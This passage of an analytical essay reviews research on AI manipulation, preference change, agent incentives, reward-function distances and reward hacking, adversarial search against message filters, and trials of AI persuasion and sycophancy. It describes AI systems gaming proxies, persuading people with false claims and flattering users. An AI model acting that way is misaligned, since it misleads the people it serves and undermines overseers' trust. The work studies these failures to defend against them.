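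ParetoUD (“UD” stands for “unambiguous desirability”) is a new proposal that first discards any policy that some reachable version of the person would consider worse than the system doing nothing. It then chooses one of the remaining policies that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another. This would allow an educational assistant to change a pupil if the pupil would approve both before and after the change.

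Carroll and colleagues worked out what a system would do under each notion in five toy examples, and rated the results as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. By their own ratings, which they say others may dispute, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never led to anything clearly undesirable. But under the constrained notion, things stayed as they would have been without the system in all five examples, and under ParetoUD they did so in four. Each of the other notions could lead to undesirable influence in at least one example. Toy examples can't show how often these failures would occur in practice, but they do show that the failures can occur even when the system has full information about every version of the person's reward function.

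Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender that considers only the next click can't carry out a slow plan to make someone addicted, because the benefit comes after that click. But it will choose clickbait, which loses the user's trust later, and a longer horizon would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues show that in a simple class of cases, the moment-by-moment objective always favours changing a person if the changed person gives higher average scores and the horizon is long enough.

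Choosing among these notions is a problem for both of Kamyshev's projects, but caution has different consequences in each. An AGI that does nothing is useless, but it doesn't manipulate anyone. If Ruth's defender does nothing, the diet advertisement reaches her. Suppose the defender follows ParetoUD, and the advertisement could turn Ruth into a keen dieter who would be glad to have received it. That version of Ruth would consider hiding the advertisement worse than doing nothing, so the defender would have to let it through. An advertiser could therefore get past a rule designed to stop an AI from wronging any version of a person, as long as the advertisement could create a version of Ruth who approved of it.

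Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive answer about what is optimal for a person whose wants change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. If AI systems can do the same, neither a defender nor an AGI needs such a theory. That would weaken Kamyshev's claim, because the theory is one of the better candidates for a shared insight.

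### Taking away the motive

Other researchers avoid the question of which changes are good by trying to build systems that have no incentive to change people. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse a system's incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows between points show what affects what. The points stand for the system's decisions, what it is trained to increase, and other facts about the world.

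One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. An arrow runs from posts to clicks, since some posts are more clickable than others. Another runs from posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to clicks. So the system can get clicks by showing the user posts she already likes, or by changing her opinions until she clicks more predictably.

Suppose the system's choice stayed the same, but her opinions became what they would have been under a different choice. If that could change how well the system does by its own measure, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over her opinions. For a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows in the diagram runs from the decision, through her opinions, to what the system is trained to increase. A developer can use this test to identify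 which incentives to worry about, but it doesn't measure how strong they are, and its results depend on the diagram being accurate.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to train a system differently. They call part of the world "delicate" if people find it hard to say what they want for it and if deliberate action could easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. When the system evaluates an action, it ignores any benefit that comes through the delicate part. If a is the action, ā a default action and Z the delicate part, the system maximises

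U(a, Z(ā)),

which is the score it would get by taking action a if Z developed as it would have under ā.

In one illustration, a robot can reach an ice cream by a long route for a reward of 1 or a short route for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot calculates as though the person would stay there whatever it did. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long route. However, if the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route.

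Ruth's recommender can use the same method, treating her taste as the delicate part and assuming by default that it stays the same. When the recommender considers two dieting videos, it scores both by taste A, giving −8, compared with 8 for gardening. A longer series of videos wouldn't make changing her taste worthwhile either. If Ruth takes up dieting for her own reasons, the recommender starts from her new taste and shows her dieting videos.

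The developer must decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision, but she doesn't have to decide which tastes are good for Ruth. She must also predict what Ruth's taste would have been by default. She can assume it stays fixed, assume it drifts naturally at some rate, or simulate how it would develop if the recommendations were random. Experiments alone can't establish effects of this kind over more than one step, so the calculation depends on a simulation or further assumptions.

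### Influence without a motive

A system with no motive to change people can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation in which users came to like whatever they saw. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if what it protects is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do much damage. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. They also say this could fail if the posts that most interest someone with her present views would also radicalise her.

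Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective makes people's wants develop differently from how they would have developed without the system. The system need not gain anything from the change. This definition covers harmful side effects, but also the good documentary about history.

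A system trained by the path-specific method isn't manipulating Ruth when her tastes drift if manipulation requires a purpose. But Klenk thinks negligence is enough, and by that standard the system may be manipulating her, because its training makes it indifferent to what happens to her opinions.

### Judging somebody else's system

An AGI's developers can try these methods on their own system, though that isn't easy if it is built on a language model. In 2023 *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reported that nobody had yet applied causal influence diagrams to such systems. The diagram must clearly separate Ruth's beliefs from her preferences, and a model may not represent people in those terms at all. Removing a motive that comes from the reward also doesn't stop manipulation that a model has learned by imitation.

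Ruth's defender still can't see inside the advertiser's software. Companies keep their recommenders secret and have little reason to let outsiders collect evidence against them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that even when Twitter published parts of its algorithm, the company withheld the trained model, which an auditor would have needed most. If the defender did obtain a diagram of the diet company's software, it would find a path from the advertisements, through Ruth's wants, to sales. But it would find such a path for nearly every advertiser, including those that sell harmless products such as umbrellas.

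A more promising test relies on behaviour. One proposed definition of an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects on the world. Researchers could create decoy accounts that respond to different kinds of pressure and see whether the messages change to match. If a decoy ignored pictures of thin women but responded to stories about illness, and its advertisements soon switched from thinness to illness, that would be evidence that the software is pursuing influence over its users. It wouldn't show that the influence is wrong, since a good tutor also changes approach when a pupil doesn't respond. Such studies also usually breach the platform's terms of use, so the researchers risk a lawsuit.

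Researchers can also measure the effect on people directly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. It tests whether its disclosure interface counteracts the steering by measuring how people's beliefs change during a conversation. It builds on work by Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden incentives could measurably shift people's beliefs during ordinary requests for advice. Measuring beliefs requires no access to the model's workings. But in an experiment, the researchers know the hidden objective because they put it there. In Ruth's inbox, a large change of belief could equally come from the sound political essay.

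Path-specific training does apply to the defender's own design. Its builders control its training, and they could treat Ruth's trust in the defender as delicate, so that it isn't rewarded for making her anxious and dependent on it. An AGI's developers could use the same method to remove any reward for winning over its supervisors. The theory of incentives can therefore help make both systems trustworthy, but it does little to help the defender recognise manipulation by others.

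### Guarding the edge of a person

Perhaps a defender could protect a person without judging her wants, much as a fence protects a garden whatever grows there. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, tries to define the boundary of a living system, such as a cell, a person or the whole of humanity, in terms that an AI could use. He divides the world into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", or the inside of the system;
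- A, the active boundary, through which the inside affects the world (for Ruth, roughly her actions);
- P, the passive boundary, through which the world affects the inside (roughly her perceptions);
- E, the environment, which is everything else.

If the boundary were perfect, the environment could affect Ruth's inside only through her perceptions, and her inside could affect the environment only through her actions. Critch measures departures from this with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the amount that knowing Y tells us about X when we already know Z. At each time t, the leak inwards, which he calls infiltration, is

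I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where V′ and A′ are the inside and the active boundary one moment later. It measures how much the environment reveals about what Ruth will think and do next, beyond what her present thoughts, actions and perceptions already reveal. He then combines the leaks over time, for instance by averaging them. "Exfiltration" is the corresponding leak outwards.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, uses a device that Ruth can't perceive to alter her brain so that she buys the diet plan. If it lands tails, she doesn't buy it. We can't predict from her earlier thoughts and perceptions whether she will buy the plan, but the coin determines it, so the infiltration is one bit. If the advertiser persuades her with pictures instead, the infiltration is zero, because the pictures reach her through her eyes. Once we know what she saw and what was in her mind,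 knowing more about the rest of the world doesn't help us predict what she will do.

By this measure, all four of Ruth's messages are equally innocent because she reads every one of them. A physics lecture and ten years of divisive news feeds are just as innocent. The advertiser's knowledge of her weakness doesn't count as exfiltration either, because she revealed it through an action, lingering on the pictures.

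Critch's definition also includes a decision rule, which might separate the cases. In his description, the rule determines a living system's next internal state and actions from its current internal state, actions and perceptions. A boundary can be crossed without being violated. For example, two single-celled organisms may open their membranes to exchange DNA, and if each does so in accordance with its own decision rule, neither has violated the other.

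In Ruth's case, this gives the advertiser an excuse. Critch defines her decision rule as whatever best predicts what she does, and he stresses that a rule can predict her well without her deciding well. If Ruth reliably buys diet plans when somebody makes her feel ashamed, that is part of her rule, and an advertiser who shames her is acting in accordance with it. To object, the defender would have to appeal to the rule Ruth would rather follow or the one that would be better for her, and guarding the boundary was supposed to avoid having to work out either.

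Somebody also has to draw the boundary. The gut bacteria in Kamyshev's example could belong to V or to E, and which one we choose determines whether they infiltrate Ruth or are part of her. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a later post based on Critch's, says it isn't clear how to specify the environment in advance, except as roughly everything that isn't the person. Nobody could calculate these quantities for Ruth either, because Critch's states describe everything in the world in full detail.

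Researchers disagree about whether the mathematics captures boundaries at all. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside, and Critch's boundary is an approximate Markov blanket with separate inward and outward channels. According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski thought that Markov blankets were the wrong tool and that no existing framework could replace them. Three other researchers disagreed with his criticism of Markov blankets, and he later revised it. He saw no fundamental reason why a suitable definition couldn't exist, and said he would like one for "trying not to violate another agent's boundary".

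Boundaries look more useful for safe AGI than for Ruth's defender. Critch wants AI to respect the boundary of humanity as a whole, and he conjectures that people with different values could agree on such a norm because information and causation mean the same thing to everyone. Nobody needs a theory of the good life to see that an AGI would violate people's boundaries if it killed them or altered their brains without their knowledge. The same standard would protect Ruth from a hidden device, but it helps less against the diet company, which only sends her pictures.

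## Is an approximate account of values good enough?

No definition of manipulation yet draws the line exactly where most people would want it. A personal defender may not need such a precise definition, because a filter that is right about most messages is still useful, and Ruth can retrieve the occasional letter from her junk folder. With an AGI, a small error about what people want might matter far more. In that case the two projects would face the same problem, but the AGI would need a more accurate solution, and someone could build a good defender while leaving most of the AGI problem unsolved.

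Kamyshev's favourite example of a harmless algorithm, the search engine, is only roughly right. Social media aims to increase the time people spend on the site, while search engines aim to reduce it, and in *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6* he calls these "nearly opposite utility functions". But in *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* he says only that search engines are "approximately" closer to what is good for people. He wanted mathematics to make this comparison precise.

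*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a measure two years earlier, a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

### How EPIC works

EPIC first removes differences that don't affect behaviour. Suppose a recommender gains 5 points whenever Ruth arrives at a recipe and loses 5 when she leaves. Once she has left, the two cancel, so the recommender has no reason to send her there. More generally, we can give every state s a number Φ(s) and add

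γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, by which the system multiplies a reward for each step it lies in the future. In the long run these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the system can't change.

Two reward functions can therefore look very different and still recommend the same behaviour. EPIC replaces each of them with a standard version:

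C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. Adding Φ terms to R changes the average by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the terms cancel.

The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions and convert it into the Pearson distance:

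D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the functions agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, as it should, since doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. But it depends on how much weight each case gets. Whoever calculates the distance has to choose these weights, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution.

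### Four pages for Ruth

Suppose a system shows Ruth one of four pages, and the choice has no later effects. The numbers are invented, and we assume we know what each page is worth to her.

| Page | Worth to Ruth | Search-like proxy | Engagement proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to growing tomatoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Recipe | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Weather forecast | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| Political quarrel that keeps her up late | −6 | −6 | 3 |

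With only one step, the standardisation has nothing to remove except a constant, and here each column already adds up to zero. The squares in each column add up to 50, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by 50. For the search-like proxy that is

ρ = (6 + 6 + 1 + 36)/50 = 0.98, so D = √(0.02/2) = 0.10.

For the engagement proxy it is

ρ = (6 + 2 − 6 − 18)/50 = −0.32, so D = √(1.32/2) ≈ 0.81.

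So "more aligned" can have a precise meaning, and in this example Kamyshev is right about which proxy is more aligned. The engagement proxy is even further from Ruth's interests than an uncorrelated set of scores would be. Comparing proxies this way for a real search engine would require the "worth to Ruth" column, and there is no agreed way to fill that in.

The search-like proxy is slightly wrong because it prefers the recipe to the tomato guide. A system that follows it gives Ruth a page worth 2 instead of 3. People who say that roughly right is good enough have this sort of mistake in mind.

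### One page in ten thousand

Suppose there is also a fifth page, which makes up one in 10,000 of the pages available, and the other four make up equal shares of the rest. The fifth page answers Ruth's question about losing weight so confidently that she never searches again, and its advice makes her ill. It is worth −10 to her, but it scores 4 on the search-like proxy, the highest of all the pages, because she clicks quickly and doesn't come back.

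With those weights, the distance between the proxy and Ruth's interests rises from 0.100 to 0.102. But a system that can find every page and picks the highest-scoring one now gives her the diet page every time.

The outcome for Ruth therefore depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose it picks some pages at random and shows her the one with the highest proxy score.

| Pages searched | Chance of finding the diet page | Average worth to Ruth of the page chosen |
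|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −5.6 |

A little searching helps Ruth a great deal. More searching makes things slightly worse at first, because the system finds the recipe more often and the tomato guide less often. Then it increasingly finds the diet page, and beyond about 1,800 pages Ruth would be better off with a page picked at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies language models that write several answers and keep the one a proxy scores highest. It calls the point where further search starts to do harm the "hacking threshold", which is five pages in Ruth's example. The paper gives an equation for the threshold, but the equation contains the true reward, so someone who knows only the proxy can't use it to decide when to stop.

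Gleave and colleagues did prove that a small EPIC distance limits the harm. If R is the person's reward function, her loss when a system optimises the proxy perfectly is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of her rewards. K allows for cases that come up more often under optimisation than in the coverage distribution. The diet page has a weight of one in 10,000, and the optimiser picks it every time, so K has to be at least 10,000. The bound then permits a loss of more than 50,000 points, when the most Ruth can lose is 13.

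They also deliberately built a case like this. In a simulated maze, a system has to steer around a wall to reach a goal. A reward function called Mirage matches the true one everywhere except near a remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. When the coverage distribution came from random exploration, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward function (0.036) that trained systems almost as well as the true one. When it came from an expert's routes, which went nowhere near the spot, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. But systems trained on Mirage scored about −30 by the true reward, compared with about −5 for systems trained on the true reward. A mixture of random and expert routes gave a distance of 0.40, which exposed the problem.

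Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible cases. This is good advice for a maze but harder to follow for messages, because someone has to think of the strange cases before an optimiser finds them.

### A distance that allows for the worst case

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. A STARC distance removes the same differences as EPIC, and also some that depend on how the environment works. For example, if an action leads to one of two outcomes on the toss of a coin, moving two points of reward from one outcome to the other doesn't change whether the action is worth taking. The distance then divides each reward function by its size and measures how far apart the results are.

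Suppose the proxy rates one way of behaving at least as highly as another. Skalse and colleagues prove that the person's loss from going along with the proxy is at most

U × (her best possible result − her worst) × d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant. This holds however weakly or strongly the system optimises. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance guarantees that some change the proxy approves of would cost her a lot. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC lacks both when loss is measured against the range of possible results.

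In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.78, and that of the STARC distance built most like EPIC was 0.86. For the five pages, a STARC distance that weights them equally is 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.10 before the diet page was added. EPIC would also give 0.64 with equal weights, but its definition allows weights that hide the diet page.

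So the mathematics Kamyshev wanted largely exists, at least for comparing two reward functions that are already written down. It also shows that "approximately aligned" has two meanings. A proxy can be close to a person's interests in the cases that usually come up, or close enough that no amount of optimisation would hurt her much. The search-like proxy is close only in the first sense.

The stronger sense is much harder to check. The theorems in *STARC* assume a finite number of states and actions. When Skalse and colleagues estimated distances in a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, they got about 0.9 for two equivalent reward functions instead of 0, though the method still ranked the reward functions correctly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that even EPIC distance can be calculated exactly only in small environments, because the calculation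 requires the reward for every possible step. An exact calculation isn't feasible for the messages Ruth might receive, because nobody could list them all.

### When an incomplete proxy ends in harm

The diet page might seem contrived, since I put it there to make the proxy fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which leaving something out always does harm in the end:

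- The person cares about several things and always prefers more of each, but the proxy leaves at least one of them out.
- These things compete for limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one of the things the proxy leaves out can fall very low.
- The system keeps optimising the same proxy until no further improvement is possible.

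The paper's example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four, but because attention is limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the two values in the proxy start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being start at about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four values are at 5, and then falls. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the system stops when both reach zero and the two values in the proxy are at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. The designers would have seen real improvement for a while, but they couldn't have used it to predict how the process would end.

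A modest defender can avoid the last two conditions in the list. Hiding a few messages can't push Ruth's well-being very low, and the defender needn't pursue the same proxy indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they revise the proxy at regular intervals to cover what currently matters most, provided that the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too fast for them. Ruth does something similar when she looks through her hidden messages on Sunday and changes her rules.

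A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy's score but lowers the score the person would give. In 2022, Skalse and three other researchers proved a theorem about systems that can vary their behaviour freely, for instance by slightly adjusting how likely they are to take each action. For such systems, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the person does and those that give everything the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem.

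The four pages show why this is so strict. A proxy that scores them 5, 1, 0 and −6 puts them in the same order as Ruth does, so a system that picks one page can't game it. But the system may also be able to choose at random. A 45 per cent chance of the tomato guide and a 55 per cent chance of the weather forecast is worth 1.9 to Ruth on average, slightly less than the recipe's 2. The proxy gives the mixture 2.25 and the recipe 1, so it ranks them in the opposite order.

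The result is more encouraging for a system with only a fixed, finite list of ways to behave. Apart from some degenerate cases, such a system always has a useful proxy that differs from the person's interests and that it can't game. A filter that must either show or hide each message is such a system, which supports the view that narrow systems can get by on less exact values. But the theorem establishes only that the proxy exists, and the builders would have to know a good deal about Ruth to recognise it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also finds no equivalent reassurance for a system that plans with a faulty model of the world, as a defender might if it predicted how each message would affect her.

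Being hackable in this sense needn't be serious. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower definition, from Laidlaw and co-authors. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving is hackable only if optimising it leaves people worse off than that ordinary behaviour did. With four pages, the search-like proxy isn't hackable by this definition, because the recipe is better for Ruth than a random page. Adding the diet page makes it hackable, even though the correlation is still 0.98.

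### Limiting the search

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to very capable AI. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes does worse than a system that knows nothing. To prevent this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They can rule out any particular failure once they know about it, but there are too many possible failures to list. Kamyshev makes a similar complaint about Facebook, which he says fought game invitations, then clickbait, then fake news, while continuing to maximise engagement.

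The proof makes the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is gives a system no information about any other. This isn't true of real values, since someone who knows that one crash diet made Ruth ill has learned something about other crash diets. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to systems that can generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the number of groups would still be enormous. Their argument about the number of groups is informal, and I find it less convincing for a model trained on most of what people have written about harm.

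They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be a mixture of the best ways to behave for a system that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designers' wishes. A cautious system chooses its behaviour P to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance of P from P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. Under a mild condition, however little the designers can say about what people want, there is some proxy and some value of λ above zero that does better than P₀. Developers already do something like this when they train a language model on human ratings and penalise it for drifting too far from the original model.

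The best theoretical case for holding protective AI to a lower standard than AGI is that an approximate account of values is good enough for a system that doesn't optimize too hard. If protective systems optimize weakly and an AGI doesn't, the builders of protective systems can use a proxy for values that would be dangerous in an AGI.

### Somebody else does the searching

A mail filter hardly searches. Ruth gets perhaps a hundred messages a day, and the filter decides whether to show or hide each one. If the senders wrote them without the filter in mind, its mistakes will stay rare.

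The diet company has a reason to go looking for those mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly passes one manipulative advertisement in a thousand. The company asks a language model for 5,000 versions, tries each on its own copy of the filter, and sends Ruth one that passes. If the filter's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

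The filter is still 99.9 per cent accurate across all the versions, but it is wrong about the only one Ruth receives. Optimisation pressure from outside now acts on the same proxy, which would not happen if the filter worked alone.

The company needn't know the filter exists. If it tests many versions of an advertisement on people who have such filters and keeps the versions that sell most, it will keep the ones that get past the filters. Kamyshev's news feed came to favour wedge issues in much the same way, without anyone having to choose them.

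A better filter helps less than one might hope. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that when a language model picks the best of n answers according to a proxy with typical error ε, the loss can grow roughly in proportion to ε√n. If an advertiser's search follows the same pattern, halving the filter's errors offsets only a fourfold increase in the number of versions, which a language model can easily write. The advertiser may well do better than the formula suggests, because a model choosing among its own answers comes across the proxy's errors by accident, whereas the advertiser selects, from the versions that pass, the one that works best on Ruth.

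The builders can also make the search harder, for instance by keeping the filter secret, limiting how often anyone may test a message against it, or giving different people different filters. *Privacy Without Regret* shows that adding randomness to a model's choice among its own answers keeps the damage within a finite limit, and the builders might apply the same idea by varying the filter's threshold unpredictably. These measures all make n smaller or less useful to the advertiser, and none of them requires a better account of what is good for Ruth.

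Kamyshev's proposal to flag whatever is "out of distribution" is still a poor test of manipulation, but it looks more sensible here because a proxy is least trustworthy on messages unlike those its builders tested, and an advertiser who searches widely enough will find such messages. A defender that flags unfamiliar messages blocks part of that search, though it also holds back some good essays.

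### How rough a defender can be

The accuracy Ruth's filter needs depends on the strongest optimiser acting on its judgements, and that may be the advertiser. People who think rough values are enough for a narrow system usually point out how little it does, and Ruth's filter does have the limited task and outside monitoring that, according to Spizzirri, often make fixed rules adequate. But a defender that was roughly right in its first year could fail in its second, with the same code and the same user, because enough people had installed it to make its mistakes worth finding.

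The developers of an AGI control λ, at least until the system is beyond their control, and can accept a less useful machine in return for a safer one. The builders of a defender are worse off in this respect, because nobody on Ruth's side can lower the advertiser's λ.

In another respect they are much better off, because the filter can be wrong fairly often as long as each mistake is small and Ruth can still recognise it afterwards. But an advertiser searching for messages that pass the filter may also find some that change what she would count as a mistake, and then her Sunday review no longer corrects the proxy.

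## What have tools that guard minds achieved without the theory?

Researchers have built several tools that do part of a personal defender's job, and have tried them on real people without first settling what manipulation is or what makes a life go well. Each team instead used a working definition of harm, often a list from earlier research, and several had a language model apply it. If such tools protect people well, that counts against Kamyshev's claim.

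### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In the trial closest to Kamyshev's original worry, a browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed on X, had a language model score the posts, and reordered them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published the following year.

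The model picked out the political posts and counted how many of eight features each one expressed. The features came from an earlier large study of threats to democracy and included hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices, distrust of other people and biased evaluation of politicised facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as harmful, and about one in ten did.

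In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The extension left every feed alone for three days, then spent seven days pushing harmful posts far down some people's feeds and adding more of them to others', while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer harmful posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could be anything from 0.15 to 4.06), but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that they match about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility. Seeing fewer of these posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, though the survey afterwards found no significant difference in their emotions.

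Nobody had to decide whether any of these posts manipulated its readers. Of Ruth's four messages, the definition applies only to the political essay, and even that would pass unless it was also hostile in several of the listed ways.

About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means the extension changed people's political feelings without most of them noticing how. The participants had consented to an experiment, but a commercial defender that did the same thing to Ruth without telling her would be using hidden influence.

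### Five ideas of a better feed

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a similar extension for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, it changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people using desktop computers. The final sample was 9,386 people, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to a control group or to one of five ranking algorithms. Each algorithm had its own idea of what a good feed contains:

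- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took stereotypically conservative positions, or the reverse.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
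- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, matched to the user's interests.

Together, the algorithms reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small reduction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less hostile than a randomly chosen person without one about 50.8 per cent of the time. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. General trust in other people, which is close to what Kamyshev means by cohesion, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence.

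Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms adopted such algorithms, because the algorithms would then reach phones and people who write posts would have a reason to be more constructive. That may be right, but those people would also have a reason to find out what the classifiers mislabel as compassion.

All five algorithms appeared to reduce hostility, although only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had individually significant effects statistically. So it may not matter much for reducing hostility which reasonable idea of a good feed the builders choose. The choice mattered more for how people felt about using the platforms. "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" made their reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations. Someone still has to decide whether a small reduction in people's hostility is worth making their feeds slightly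 less pleasant.

Builders can leave that decision to the user. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and co-authors that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Ruth would then choose her own definition, provided nobody had already changed what she considers wise.

### How good machines are at persuading

Most posts in a feed address a wide audience, but a chatbot can answer one person's objections as she raises them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive such conversations are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed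 people's ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research before they first competed. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers.

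The effects of one conversation mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. However, an advertiser could talk to Ruth every week rather than just once.

The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were poor at noticing them. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied (correlation 0.05).

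This makes it harder to say what a defender should block. Offering reasons is the standard example of legitimate influence, so a detector trained to spot guilt trips and flattery might let through the most persuasive messages Ruth receives. A detector that blocked everything persuasive would also keep useful information from her. Checking the claims is more promising, and is roughly what Tarsney's notes in the margin would do.

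### Telling people to be careful

A warning is much easier to build than a detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5, and the model was instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short paragraph warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side.

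The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1 per cent (confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Orchinik and Rand also pooled the results in points, and found a reduction of about 2 on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference. The experiments measured any movement towards the side the AI argued for, without defining manipulation.

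Warnings had much less effect in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). A sycophantic AI flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In this experiment, 2,610 people described a real conflict in their lives to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. Some of them saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version of the banner warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and another added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

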